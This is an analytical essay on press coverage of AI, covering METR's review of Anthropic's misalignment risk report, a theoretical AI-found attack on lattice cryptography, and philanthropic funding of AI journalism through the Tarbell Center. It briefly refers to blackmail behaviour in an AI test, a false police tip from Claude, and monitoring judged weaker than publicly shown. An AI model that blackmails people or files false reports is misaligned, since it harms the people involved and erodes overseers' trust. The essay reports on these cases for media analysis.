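Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

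The difference in reasons matters more than the agreement. If a model is safe because its developer trained it well, the next model may be safe too, but if it is safe because it can't do much damage, that protection shrinks with each more capable release. A headline saying that outside evaluators agreed with Anthropic would have been true but would have misled most readers.

METR had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public one. Those examples led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who read every published page would therefore have formed too favorable an opinion. This is the clearest harm from selective publication in the five cases, because people who saw the missing material have said that it was less favorable to the company.

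Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that instead of publishing it, the company would let outside evaluators see it and publish their conclusions. Readers then have to trust the evaluator and the terms of its access. METR disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review or redacted any part of it, that it made no redactions, and that its feedback changed no conclusions. METR also called the review relatively lightweight because it rested on the internal report alone.

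The writer Zvi Mowshowitz covered the review a week after it appeared, in a newsletter titled *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), where anyone who follows AI safety closely could have found it. It is harder to say why newspapers did not cover it. They may have seen little news in a long technical review that partly agrees with a company and has no victim, launch or quotable disaster. METR also may not have promoted it to reporters.

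METR published two more documents on November 5, after Anthropic had given it much deeper access than in October. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The public therefore had to take more of what METR saw on trust than in October, though METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

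### An attack on encryption that nobody can run

The facts available on November 30, 2026, were enough for a frightening story. An unreleased AI model had found an attack on lattice cryptography, a family of encryption methods that governments want people to adopt because it should withstand quantum computers.

Anthropic said from the start that the results "do not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems," as quoted in Inquisitr's *Anthropic says Claude models found theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption* (2026). The company had tried to use the method against widely used encryption schemes and failed.

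Before publication, on November 16, Anthropic had shared the work with several members of a panel of outside cryptographers. The panel's report, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), came out on the same day as the papers. The panel found that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks on the two main US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and that those earlier attacks were already far from feasible. Even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards with the new attack.

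The finding still matters because of how the work needed to break a system grows with its size, n. If breaking it takes about 2^n steps, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the work by 2^256. The new attack is quasi-polynomial, which means that the number of steps grows roughly like n raised to the power of log n. If we leave out the other factors in the formula and use base-2 logarithms, the same doubling raises the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81, which is about 131,000 times as much work. Making such a system larger would therefore add much less protection than cryptographers had believed. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and get stronger by adding more components, and the attack's advantage doesn't apply to that kind of growth.

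Several headline writers correctly conveyed that the attack was not a practical threat. CyberScoop ran Otto's *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention, not a reason to worry* (2026), and eSecurity Planet ran Jungco's *Claude Finds a Theoretical Post-Quantum Attack* (2026). Inquisitr also used "theoretical" in its headline, and in the line below quoted an MIT cryptographer who said the attack would need quantum computers "larger than the Earth." On December 3, NIST, the US agency that issues the standards, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

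The small errors in this coverage tended to reassure readers. The line under Otto's headline described the research as weakening the mathematics behind the two standards "only slightly." The attack is a large theoretical improvement, though it doesn't make the standards any easier to break today. The panel also expected somebody to improve the attack soon and wasn't sure whether that would eventually threaten systems in use. The word "theoretical" is correct, but a reader could take it to mean that no further risk is expected.

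Tech Report's *Anthropic's Lattice Findings: No Panic, But Migrate Now* (2026), by Chowdhary, paired the papers with a call from the National Security Agency and several large companies to move quickly to post-quantum encryption. A reader might conclude that Anthropic's attack had prompted the call. According to Britain's cybersecurity agency, the urgency that week came from separate, unpublished discoveries about the encryption now in use. The cryptographers also recommended continuing the move, but their reason was that older systems would fall to a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires.

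The lattice story had advantages the others lacked. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that found it, and the experts had two weeks with the results before reporters needed a comment. Anthropic chose whom to approach first, which gave it some influence over who would be ready to talk. But the panel gave advice that wasn't especially convenient for the company, urging AI labs to disclose what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each.

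### Where the errors came in

The failures fall into four kinds, and reporters had very different chances of avoiding them.

| Failure | Clearest example | Where it arose | What could have fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost context | Blackmail headlines that left out the test | Newsrooms | Rereading the system card |
| Overstated consequence | "Too dangerous to release" | Newsrooms, after an embargoed company email | Keeping the company's wording |
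| Missing outside check | GPT-2's abilities | OpenAI, by withholding the full model | Access for outside researchers |
| Selective publication | Examples left out of the public Risk Report | Anthropic | A reviewer who had seen the full version |

An editor could have prevented the first two kinds of problem in minutes by checking the story against the document. Checking a company's claim independently takes at least a phone call, as with the Philadelphia police, and sometimes requires access that only the company can grant. Reporters usually can't tell when a company has left something out, so the most they can do is mention that the company chose what to publish.

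In the GPT-2 and blackmail test stories, the companies' documents were worded more carefully than the headlines. This complicates the charge that the press repeats what the industry tells it, since following the documents more closely would have made those headlines more accurate. The charge better fits subtler cases, such as the public Risk Report. A reporter who summarized it faithfully would have repeated an account of Anthropic's monitoring that METR, which had seen more, considered too favorable.

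All five stories began with something a company had published, so they provide little evidence about the opposite charge, that reporters pass on the fears of safety-minded donors. The METR review comes closest to testing that charge. If newsrooms were eager to amplify the worries of safety groups, we would expect them to cover a nonprofit's finding that a leading company couldn't rule out misalignment. Newspapers seem to have ignored that finding, while a tip to a police website that was caught by a spam filter made headlines around the world.

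## What reporters say about covering AI

Comparing a story with its source document shows what a reporter kept and cut, but seldom why. Some researchers have asked reporters directly, but their samples are small or self-selected. The Reuters Institute surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 British journalists in 2024, mainly about how they use AI in their own work. Nobody seems to have surveyed reporters as thoroughly about covering AI.

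### Where reporters get their information

The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that trains and supports journalists, studied AI coverage between June and September 2024 to help plan its own program on the subject. The study, Fermiano and Goerg's *From Hype to Reality*, drew on interviews with 12 experts and a survey of 90 journalists in 32 countries. Most of the experts were researchers, lawyers or heads of nonprofits, and only a few were journalists. The Center sent out the survey link by email and social media, and journalists chose whether to respond. Half of those who did had written at least one story about AI.

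The experts thought that reporters often learned of new developments from press releases and industry events. One said that a legal scholar with something to say about AI will find no reporters in the room "because the journalist is already in the company's conference." Another described calls from reporters who suspected that a technology was harmful and wanted a quick explanation of why. The expert considered this a version of the same problem, since a reporter in a hurry can copy a critic's claims as easily as a company's.

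The journalists' own answers suggest that company material often reaches them indirectly. They could name more than one main source of information about AI.

| Main source of information on AI | Share of the 90 journalists |
|---|---|
| News sites | 63% |
| Academic journals | 49% |
| Social media posts from scientists or academic institutions | 42% |
| Social media posts from news sites | 38% |
| Social media posts from tech companies | 32% |
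| Reports from nonprofits | 32% |
| Tech industry public relations | 31% |

A reporter who never opens a press release can still pick up a company's claim from another outlet that did.

A much larger survey gives a higher figure for publicity material. Cision's *PR Emerges as the Primary Source for Journalists in High-Pressure Newsrooms* (2026) reports that 66% of nearly 2,000 journalists, on all beats and in 19 markets, relied on press releases, pitches and media kits for story ideas. The two figures don't conflict, because a journalist can get an idea from a release without using it as a main source of information. Cision sells services to publicists, so it has an interest in the result. The Australian Associated Press carried the result on its site as a press release.

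### Knowledge and time

When the Pulitzer Center asked survey respondents what kept journalists in their region from reporting on AI in depth, 53% chose a lack of training in holding AI companies and users to account, 51% chose a poor understanding of basic concepts, and 34% chose difficulty in getting data or sources. The Center offers such training and wrote the list of options, which may have raised the first figure. The study may also have overrepresented the Center's own contacts. Of the nine journalists it singled out as leaders in the field, one had created a training series with the Center and another belonged to two of the Center's reporting networks.

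Nearly every account mentions a shortage of time. Svea Eckert, a German television journalist, spent a fellowship interviewing reporters in newsrooms across the country. She told the European Science-Media Hub's *Covering AI* that the speed of the news conflicts with the time it takes to understand the technology, but didn't say how many people she had interviewed. In the Cision survey, 49% of journalists cited pressures that included shrinking budgets and staff cuts, according to PRSA's *Journalists Rely on PR Contacts for Story Ideas, Report Finds* (2026).

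### Eighteen journalists in China

The most detailed interviews come from China, where the government has made AI a national priority. For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 journalists, chosen to represent a range of organizations and subjects, for 40 to 90 minutes each between February and September 2024. Fifteen worked for national, provincial or municipal outlets, two worked for private ones, and one was a freelancer. Only two covered technology as their main beat, so the interviews mostly show how generalists handle AI.

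The reporters' coverage mainly followed events such as summits, product launches, cases of misuse and new regulations. A journalist at a national broadcaster said reporters would cover AI if it was a hot topic at a forum, where plenty of experts were already on hand. But those experts disagreed about how close AI was to human thinking and how urgent the safety problem was. The newsroom couldn't tell who was right, so it might leave out some of the conflicting views, especially any that seemed radical. In this way, a disputed risk can be left out of the news without a company or donor asking for it.

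Several of the journalists interviewed were open about favoring good news. One at a national news agency said reports would include more on AI's positive side because AI was a new productive force. The same journalist had produced a guide to spotting deepfakes used in fraud, with advice from the police and technology companies.

Kuai's specific examples of company pressure all come from one reporter, at a private technology outlet. The reporter said that when a negative story appears, the company's publicity staff immediately contact the journalist and try to get it retracted. Technology companies have invested in some Chinese news outlets, and the reporter would check with a supervisor before using inside information about a major company. The other interviewees may have met similar pressure without mentioning it, since Kuai's prepared questions covered difficulties in general but did not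 ask about publicity staff or investors.

Most of the 18 didn't think they were contributing to hype. Some acknowledged a degree of hype, while others said AI was important enough to deserve the attention.

However, people's descriptions of their own work are a poor guide to what they publish. One municipal newspaper reporter told Kuai that journalists "can't simply take someone's word" that AI will change the world, but also said that the news media "selectively tells the truth" and concentrates on the beneficial side. The reporter may have believed both statements, and only reading the articles would show which was closer to the truth. An earlier analysis of critical Chinese coverage, which Kuai summarizes, found that reporters aimed their criticism at technology companies while portraying the state as a responsible guardian.

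Interviews are even weaker evidence of influences that reporters don't notice. A reporter can describe an angry call from a publicist, but probably can't say how a story would have turned out if a friendly scientist at the company hadn't explained the results first. Reporters funded by foundation grants would have the same trouble judging a grant's effect. Neither Kuai's questions nor the Pulitzer Center's survey topics covered philanthropic money, so the two studies are evidence only about the first charge, that reporters repeat what the industry says.

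### Producing hype and policing it

Kuai's article belongs to a special issue of *Digital Journalism*. The issue's introduction, *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026) by Dodds and colleagues, argues that journalists are both "hype makers and hype watchers," where hype means exaggerated promises that attract money and legitimacy to a technology before it delivers. In this account, reporters need not be gullible or corrupt to help spread these promises; they do so through ordinary habits, above all their choice of whom to call. Reporters covering automation used to rely on government officials and administrators, for example, but turned to technology executives once the subject became "AI." Each call may have been sensible, since the executives knew the products, but together the calls gave the industry more influence over what the news was about.

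Newsrooms can have their own reasons to go along with AI hype. Dodds and colleagues describe staff at the Associated Press who relabeled existing automation projects as AI to win funding and standing. In China, a journalist at a national outlet told Kuai that managers had urged everyone to learn about AI and follow it closely since ChatGPT became popular. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (2025) adds that news organizations can gain standing either by adopting hype or by resisting it. The wish to be seen as skeptical may tempt an outlet to dismiss a correct warning.

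The introduction summarizes other people's studies and has no new data. Its central idea is hard to disprove, because almost any article about AI either promotes the technology or questions it. The claim about sourcing is easier to test, and the study by Vicsek and colleagues partly supports it: articles with one-sided sourcing tended to be favorable but seldom made grand promises.

### Are the warnings sincere?

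Reporters who cover AI disagree about how far to trust the people who build it. In May 2026, The Objective asked several of these reporters what ethical coverage would require.

Jasmine Sun, who writes a newsletter about Silicon Valley and contributes to The Atlantic, thinks reporters should accept that executives mean what they say. Sun cited the prediction by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that half of white-collar jobs will disappear by 2030. "That doesn't mean he's right," Sun said, "but he isn't making it up as a marketing claim." By contrast, Ed Zitron, who hosts the podcast Better Offline and also works in public relations, said that AI companies are "actively incentivized to mislead you" and that the best reporting gets past their marketing.

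Sun and Zitron could both be right, because an executive can sincerely hold a belief that also helps to sell the product. Sun's point matters for a profile of Amodei, but it is very weak evidence about jobs. A reporter still has to ask how Amodei arrived at the figure of half and the date of 2030, and what economists without a stake in Anthropic think of his reasoning.

METR's finding about Anthropic's monitoring supports Zitron's warning, but on GPT-2 and the blackmail test the companies were more careful than the headline writers. A reporter who distrusted everything from OpenAI or Anthropic might have dismissed their caveats along with their publicity. A company's motive to mislead also doesn't show whether it is exaggerating a danger or playing one down. Zitron seems aware of the risk of overcorrecting, and told The Objective that he starts every story prepared to be wrong.

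### How close should reporters get?

Sun also wants more technology reporters to live in the San Francisco Bay Area, where most of the companies are. "You wouldn't cover the White House from San Francisco," she said. Cade Metz of the New York Times lives in San Francisco but recommends traveling to places such as Toronto, Europe and China, where people see the technology very differently.

Radhika Rajkumar, an editor at ZDNet, said that reporters who don't meet people in person may find it harder to get sources. A reporter who knows a company's engineers can learn about a failed test before the press office writes it up, or hear that staff disagree with the official account.

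Living nearby can also make a shared opinion look like independent agreement. In March 2025 the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein wrote that "person after person" from AI laboratories and government had come to him to say that human-level AI was about to arrive, as quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2025). Those people had direct knowledge of the technology, which is a good reason to listen to them, but many of them also read the same papers and talk to one another.

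Reporters can find some facts only outside San Francisco. Police in Philadelphia supplied the timeline of Claude's false tip, and an expert in the Pulitzer Center's study complained that too few reporters visit the communities in poorer countries where workers prepare the data that AI systems learn from. A single reporter can cover both AI companies and workers in poorer countries. Billy Perrigo, who wrote TIME's exclusive on Opus 4, had won the 2022 Orwell Prize for "Inside Facebook's African Sweatshop."

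Rajkumar put more weight on understanding the products, because a reporter who doesn't know how a product works can't judge what a marketing executive says about it. Sun has met technology journalists who had never used ChatGPT, and thought this made their descriptions out of date. Trying a product is a good way to check a claim that it can summarize a contract, but it is much less useful for checking the dangers in the most alarming stories, which tend to involve unreleased models or versions without safeguards. Trying a product can also mislead a reporter. One journalist told Kuai that the results of a newsroom's experiments mostly "read like bullshit," but wondered whether the free version of the app was to blame.

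### The complaint that reporters dismiss AI

Shakeel Hashim, a former news editor at The Economist, thinks the press has been too skeptical of AI companies' claims that they will soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across a wide range of mental tasks. In his December 2024 essay *The media reckons with AGI*, he wrote that most journalists met talk of AGI with "an eyeroll and a scoff" and took it for a marketing stunt, while many people inside the companies expected to succeed within two years. Hashim told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2025), in *38.4 - Shakeel Hashim on AI Journalism*, that the skepticism was justified, since technologists had so often promised to change the world. But he wanted reporters to ask what would happen to politics, the economy and public safety if the companies are right this time.

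Hashim compared this with climate change. The NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in 1988 that climate change was real and imminent, and journalists then treated it for decades as a debate with two equal sides. The comparison is imperfect because Hansen wasn't selling anything, although Hashim also cited independent scientists who took the possibility seriously. Charlie Warzel of The Atlantic takes nearly the opposite view. He told Straight Arrow News that a healthy press should focus on what is possible now, not on hypotheticals.

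That advice is hard to follow when companies don't release their strongest models, because reporters can't know exactly what is possible now. A reporter who decided in 2024 that talk of AI doing expert research was only marketing would also have been badly prepared for the lattice cryptography story two years later.

If Hashim was right about newsrooms in 2024, they were not passing on the fears of safety-minded donors on a large scale. The rarity of existential risk in the article counts is consistent with this. But Hashim relied on conversations with reporters, not a survey, and was grants director at the Tarbell Center, a nonprofit that funds AI journalism and so has a reason to think the subject is neglected.

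Another Tarbell employee repeated the complaint in *The Case for Journalism on AI*, an early 2025 post on a forum for effective altruists. One reader objected that doubting rapid progress is a valid opinion, and the employee conceded that the charge of marketing hype was "not baseless." Another reader criticized articles that give no reasons for their position, whether they rewrite publicity material or just express distaste for Silicon Valley.

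### How many reporters cover AI?

The same post contains the only available estimate of the field's size, attributed to Hashim, of about 20 journalists worldwide who cover AI full-time and roughly 100 who cover it part-time, not counting Tarbell's own fellows. The post doesn't explain how Hashim arrived at these numbers or what counted as full-time. It also encouraged people to apply for Tarbell's fellowship, and a small field makes a stronger case for joining.

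The figure for part-time reporters is especially doubtful. Metz described himself as "essentially the only reporter covering this stuff" at the New York Times when ChatGPT appeared, but he told The Objective that AI then became part of everyone's beat. A reporter who covers schools or the courts may now write about AI every month without appearing on a list of AI reporters. Hashim told Filan that many national news desks had hired AI reporters and that there was more coverage than he would have expected a couple of years earlier. Nobody seems to have published a later count, but the number of specialists has probably grown, because AI was one of the few subjects on which newsrooms were trying to expand.

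Even if the true number of full-time specialists were several times higher, an AI company could brief most of them in a single video call. Many of the other journalists covering the story would be generalists working from the company's announcement or the specialists' articles.

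## Philanthropic funding of AI reporting

So few reporters specialize in AI that anyone who pays for a dozen more can change the field. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a San Francisco nonprofit launched in 2022, trains reporters and pays them to work in other organizations' newsrooms. Hashim's estimate of about 20 full-time AI reporters worldwide left out Tarbell's fellows. The center's 2025 class had 16, which would have increased the total by about a quarter even if the true number was 60. Most of the center's money comes from Coefficient Giving, so it is the obvious case for testing the charge that safety-minded donors shape the news.

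### Where Tarbell's money comes from

Some of the fellowship's early support went through Training for Good. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, recommended a grant of $575,000 for the fellowship and Training for Good's general costs, and later raised it to $999,000, according to the copy of the record in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*. The foundation placed the grant under its work on "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction." That wording describes building a movement more than improving the news, although the foundation may have expected the program to do both.

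Much larger sums followed. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists 17 grants totaling almost $26 million from 2022 to 2026.

| Donor | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 5 | $23,100,930 | 89% |
| Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | 3 | $2,110,000 | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | 1 | $593,334 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | 1 | $150,000 | 1% |
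| Seven others | 7 | $39,193 | under 1% |

The total isn't exact. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* names donors missing from the database, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. The database also still includes six donations, totaling $28,650, that the Tarbell Center returned in September 2026 because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison. Ellison had pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX.

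Published figures for Coefficient Giving's support vary widely. Fox News put it at more than $4.7 million. That number still appeared in late November 2026 in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). Manifund's figure is almost five times as high. The lower figure may leave out the most recent grants.

Either way, Tarbell depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving. Even if the donor gives no instructions, Tarbell's staff may think about what could put the next grant at risk, just as a reporter with good access to Anthropic may think about what could put the next interview at risk.

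### Who pays the fellows and who edits them

The program lasts a year, according to Tarbell Center's *Fellowship*. Fellows spend the first three months on a full-time remote course in AI and journalism, with guest lectures and graded assignments, and meet for a week-long summit. They then work as newsroom reporters for nine months, sometimes extended by another year. Salaries range from $75,000 to $120,000, and up to $135,000 for senior fellows with at least seven years' experience.

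Tarbell pays those salaries, so newsrooms get reporters they might not otherwise be able to afford. The program grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. At the current pay scale, 16 fellows would earn at least $1.2 million a year.

Tarbell screens applicants with a work test and an interview, and newsrooms choose fellows from those who pass both. The host's editors then take charge of the fellows. In December 2025, Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reported that Time had taken four fellows over several years and that The Verge largely treated its fellows like junior employees. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and The Verge's parent company said that fellows answered to the publication's editors and not to Tarbell,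 though none of them would discuss it on the record. Semafor had also taken a fellow, but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

A reporter paid by an outside funder can shift a newsroom's priorities even if the reporter's articles are impeccable. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow started. The fellowship didn't cause the layoffs, but when an outlet cuts jobs it pays for and keeps one that a funder pays for, the funded reporter's subject takes up a larger share of the remaining coverage.

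### The $10 million fund

*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, October 4, 2026) reported that Tarbell would start giving money to newsrooms directly. The first grant, $480,000, went to "Machine Gods," a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, the former hosts of "Hard Fork," make with NPR. Another $250,000 went to NPR's Power and Influence desk for coverage of how AI intersects with politics and money.

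Tarbell's earlier grants totaled about $400,000 over four years, in amounts of $1,000 to $20,000, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The podcast alone therefore received more than all the previous recipients combined. Most new grants will range from $50,000 to $500,000, but multimillion-dollar grants are possible.

Newton already had a connection to the center. Creative Writing News listed him on the panel that evaluated applications for Tarbell's smaller reporting grants, alongside Hashim and editors with experience at the Wall Street Journal and Axios. Roose told Semafor that Newton had worked with Tarbell through his newsletter, Platformer, and that the center hadn't interfered in editorial decisions. The podcast Newton co-hosts received Tarbell's largest announced award, the kind of overlap a small field produces, but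 there is no sign that he had any part in awarding it.

### The NBC News story

The best-documented dispute over Tarbell's funding began when NBC News published a story by a Tarbell fellow reporting that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticized it. One of the nonprofits in the story was the Future of Life Institute, which warns about AI risk and had given money to Tarbell. NBC did not mention this connection when it published the story.

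OpenAI complained privately to NBC. According to Tani, it objected to who had paid the reporter, not to the reporting. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article. Tani's account, published on December 7, 2025, dates the story to October in one passage and to "last month" in another, so the exact sequence is uncertain. The Washington Examiner also mentioned the disclosure but didn't make clear that NBC added it only after a complaint.

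OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor on the affair. Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, accused the company of trying to discredit independent reporting instead of answering it, and an executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell said OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward." OpenAI had a motive to change the subject. It also has its own ties to the press. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) counts $25 million that the company has given to US newsrooms.

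But the company was right about the omission. The Future of Life Institute was one of the alleged victims in the story, and readers deciding how much to trust a sympathetic account of the institute would want to know that it had helped fund the reporter's fellowship. Its $150,000 is only 0.6% of what Manifund's database records, though its share was probably larger when the story ran. Barrios and colleagues found that a small payment can reduce trust nearly as much as a large one.

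The connection was easy to miss because the money had passed through an intermediary. NBC's editors knew that Tarbell paid their fellow, but to spot the problem they would have had to compare Tarbell's donor list with the names in each story, and nobody seems to have done so before publication. The missing disclosure didn't make the reporting on OpenAI's threats any less accurate, but it gave OpenAI a legitimate complaint that drew attention away from them.

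Tani also asked a leading thinker on nonprofit media ethics for an opinion of the fellowship, but the expert declined because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

### Choosing what to fund

The critics' best argument is that grantmakers exercise editorial power when they choose which pitches to fund, before anyone starts writing and even if nobody later changes the reporter's copy. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* makes this argument most fully, though its language is otherwise closer to a tirade. Tarbell's reporting grants are worth thousands of dollars. An independent panel judges the applications, and the center's own staff decide when the judges disagree.

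Suppose ten reporters apply for grants, five to write about catastrophic AI risk and five to write about how hospitals use AI. The funder backs four of the first group and one of the second. The five funded reporters work honestly, the funder never contacts their editors, and every article is accurate. Readers still get four stories about catastrophe for each one about hospitals, even though the applicants were evenly split.

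Tarbell's appeals to donors and applicants support this argument better than Dossier's rhetoric does. In *Fund in-depth reporting on AI and its impacts*, Tarbell Grants promised donors that it would fund "stories that would otherwise go unreported," including work on current and future harms from the most advanced models and on lobbying over AI policy. *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, a notice on an effective altruism forum, said that journalists can "drive engagement with specific policy proposals" and hold AI companies to account. It described the ideal applicant as someone already thinking deeply about the implications of transformative AI.

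If Tarbell's claim to donors is true, its money changes what the public reads. The center can't consistently deny this, and strictly speaking it doesn't, because its promise of independence covers the content of a story. The critics' concern is whether the story gets written at all.

The claim might be exaggerated, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is broadly sympathetic to the center's aims, wrote in a 2025 review reproduced by Manifund that there was more technology reporting every day and that people trying to do this work might not need fellowships. To the extent newsrooms would have hired the same people and run the same stories anyway, the donors gained little influence.

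Donors can change coverage by choosing which subjects get a reporter, but even a large influence wouldn't necessarily be a distortion. Editors make the same choice, and they may have been neglecting AI risk. Few of the counted articles discuss existential risk, but some readers will think that is still too many and others far too few. Whether donors have pushed coverage in the wrong direction depends on how dangerous AI is, which is what the reporters are supposed to be investigating.

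Tarbell also publishes its own opinions in a newsletter called Transformer. *Editorial standards and ethics* states that the newsletter has a set of core views, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving and welcomes debate beyond those views. On November 9, 2026, its editor called for Jensen Huang to resign as chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, according to 凤凰网. Huang stepped down three days later, and the board reappointed him on November 23. That account does not suggest that the article caused the resignation. Newspapers also run opinion alongside news, but a newsroom that takes a Tarbell fellow should know that the organization paying the salary has public positions on the companies the fellow will cover.

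### Firewalls and editors

Crosson says that Tarbell keeps donors out of its work and stays out of coverage at the newsrooms it supports. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support. Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director, told Semafor that the foundation has no involvement in coverage decisions. Bajekal was previously executive editor of Time, which has hosted fellows.

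The second firewall, between Tarbell and the newsrooms, is more credible because the newsrooms have their own reason to enforce it. An editor at Bloomberg or the Los Angeles Times would lose a great deal by letting an outside group dictate a story, and gains only one junior reporter by taking part. The first firewall depends more on trust, since the public can't see what passes between Tarbell and the foundation that provides nearly nine-tenths of its money. Neither firewall affects the choice of fellows and grantees, which Tarbell has to make in order to operate.

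Fellows have also written about companies on both sides of the argument over AI safety. Tani thought editors should be cautious about accepting ideologically motivated money, but acknowledged that fellows had produced newsworthy scoops, some positive about AI and some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

The new fund's priorities are broader than those of the older reporting grants. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists lobbying and campaign finance, policy in three jurisdictions, AI in China, effects on jobs and AI's "transformative potential," as well as scrutiny of the leading companies. A newsroom could win a grant for reporting on AI's benefits. Applications close on December 11, 2026, after which it will be possible to count how many do.

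Some people whom Tarbell fellows have interviewed think well of them. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn wrote in September 2025 that Tarbell's journalists were often less experienced than their colleagues but had usually read the relevant paper, asked critical questions and made far fewer factual errors. He wrote this while recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, and he was drawing on personal experience rather than a systematic comparison, though the claim is specific enough to check.

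### What the Washington Examiner found

The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and concluded that the donors were paying for stories that amplified their own concerns. It found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics. Other stories covered chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, data security, biased models and the energy that data centers use.

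The review gives no counts and doesn't compare the fellows with anyone else. Its list of topics shows little on its own, because it closely resembles the AI coverage in any large newspaper. Similar subjects dominated the harm stories that Allaham and colleagues collected, nearly all written by people Tarbell had never paid. Several of the Examiner's examples are the present harms that critics say a focus on extinction crowds out.

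The Examiner also framed its argument so that almost any coverage by the fellows would have supported it. It acknowledged that some fellows had written positive stories, but said the same reporters often wrote negative ones too. Its main example was the fellow at the South China Morning Post, who reported in October 2025 that AI had made a Chinese company's research more efficient, and a few days later covered a study suggesting that flattering chatbots may harm mental health. Most people would consider that mix normal for a reporter covering AI. The Examiner added that negative headlines attract more readers, but this is true of news in general and gives every editor a reason to run them, with or without a grant.

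### How to test the charge fairly

A better study would compare each fellow with colleagues who cover AI on the same desk, before and after the fellow's placement. For example, a reporter might devote 10% of their AI stories to catastrophic risk before the fellowship and 25% during it. If their colleagues' share rose from 10% to 20% over the same period because there was more such news, the fellowship would account for at most five points of the reporter's 15-point increase.

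The timing of any difference would help to explain it.

| Result | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Fellows wrote about catastrophe more than their colleagues did, but no more than before the program | Tarbell selects people with that interest |
| Fellows shifted toward catastrophe and their colleagues didn't | The training or the funding influenced them |
| Fellows and colleagues shifted together | Events or editors changed the coverage |
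| Fellows match their colleagues, but the outlet runs more AI stories than similar outlets without a fellow | The money bought more coverage without changing its emphasis |

Colleagues are an imperfect comparison group. An editor may give the fellow the safety stories because the fellow has just spent three months studying the subject, and some fellows will have published too little beforehand to establish a pattern. Applicants who reached the newsroom interviews but didn't get a place would be a useful second comparison group. They wanted the same job and passed the same work test, so later differences between them and the fellows would be more likely to come from the program.

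Coders should read the articles with the bylines and disclosures removed. Besides topic, they should record whether each article is accurate, whether it is less critical of Anthropic than of OpenAI, and how many of its sources take money from Tarbell's donors. The last measure might matter most, because a fellow could write about a mundane subject and still always rely on experts from the same few organizations, perhaps after meeting them as guest lecturers.

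The sample would be small, because the 2024 and 2025 classes had 23 fellows between them and multiple articles by the same reporter aren't independent evidence. Such a study could detect a large effect but might easily miss a modest one. Tarbell could make it much more informative by sharing its application scores with outside researchers, who could then compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff. No published study appears to have done any of this.

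### Donors who own part of an AI company

Donors may have money at stake as well as convictions. In March 2024, the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar, paid $1.5 million for Anthropic shares that the bankrupt FTX was selling. The shares were worth more than $55 million when Anthropic's stock began trading in November 2026. These figures come from 凤凰网, which took them from the American site ZeroHedge. Garrison Lovely had already disclosed the investment in 2025, in the article that criticized Anthropic's safety policy.

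Jasmine Sun, the writer who argued that Amodei's job forecast was sincere, held the same kind of residency as Lovely in the first half of 2026 and received $50,000. On November 17, the New York Times announced that it had hired her to write about AI for its opinion section. The next day, as Anthropic priced its stock offering, the Times published her essay on what the company's employees believe and whether its safety mission could survive a public listing. The Times did not disclose her earlier income from an Anthropic shareholder.

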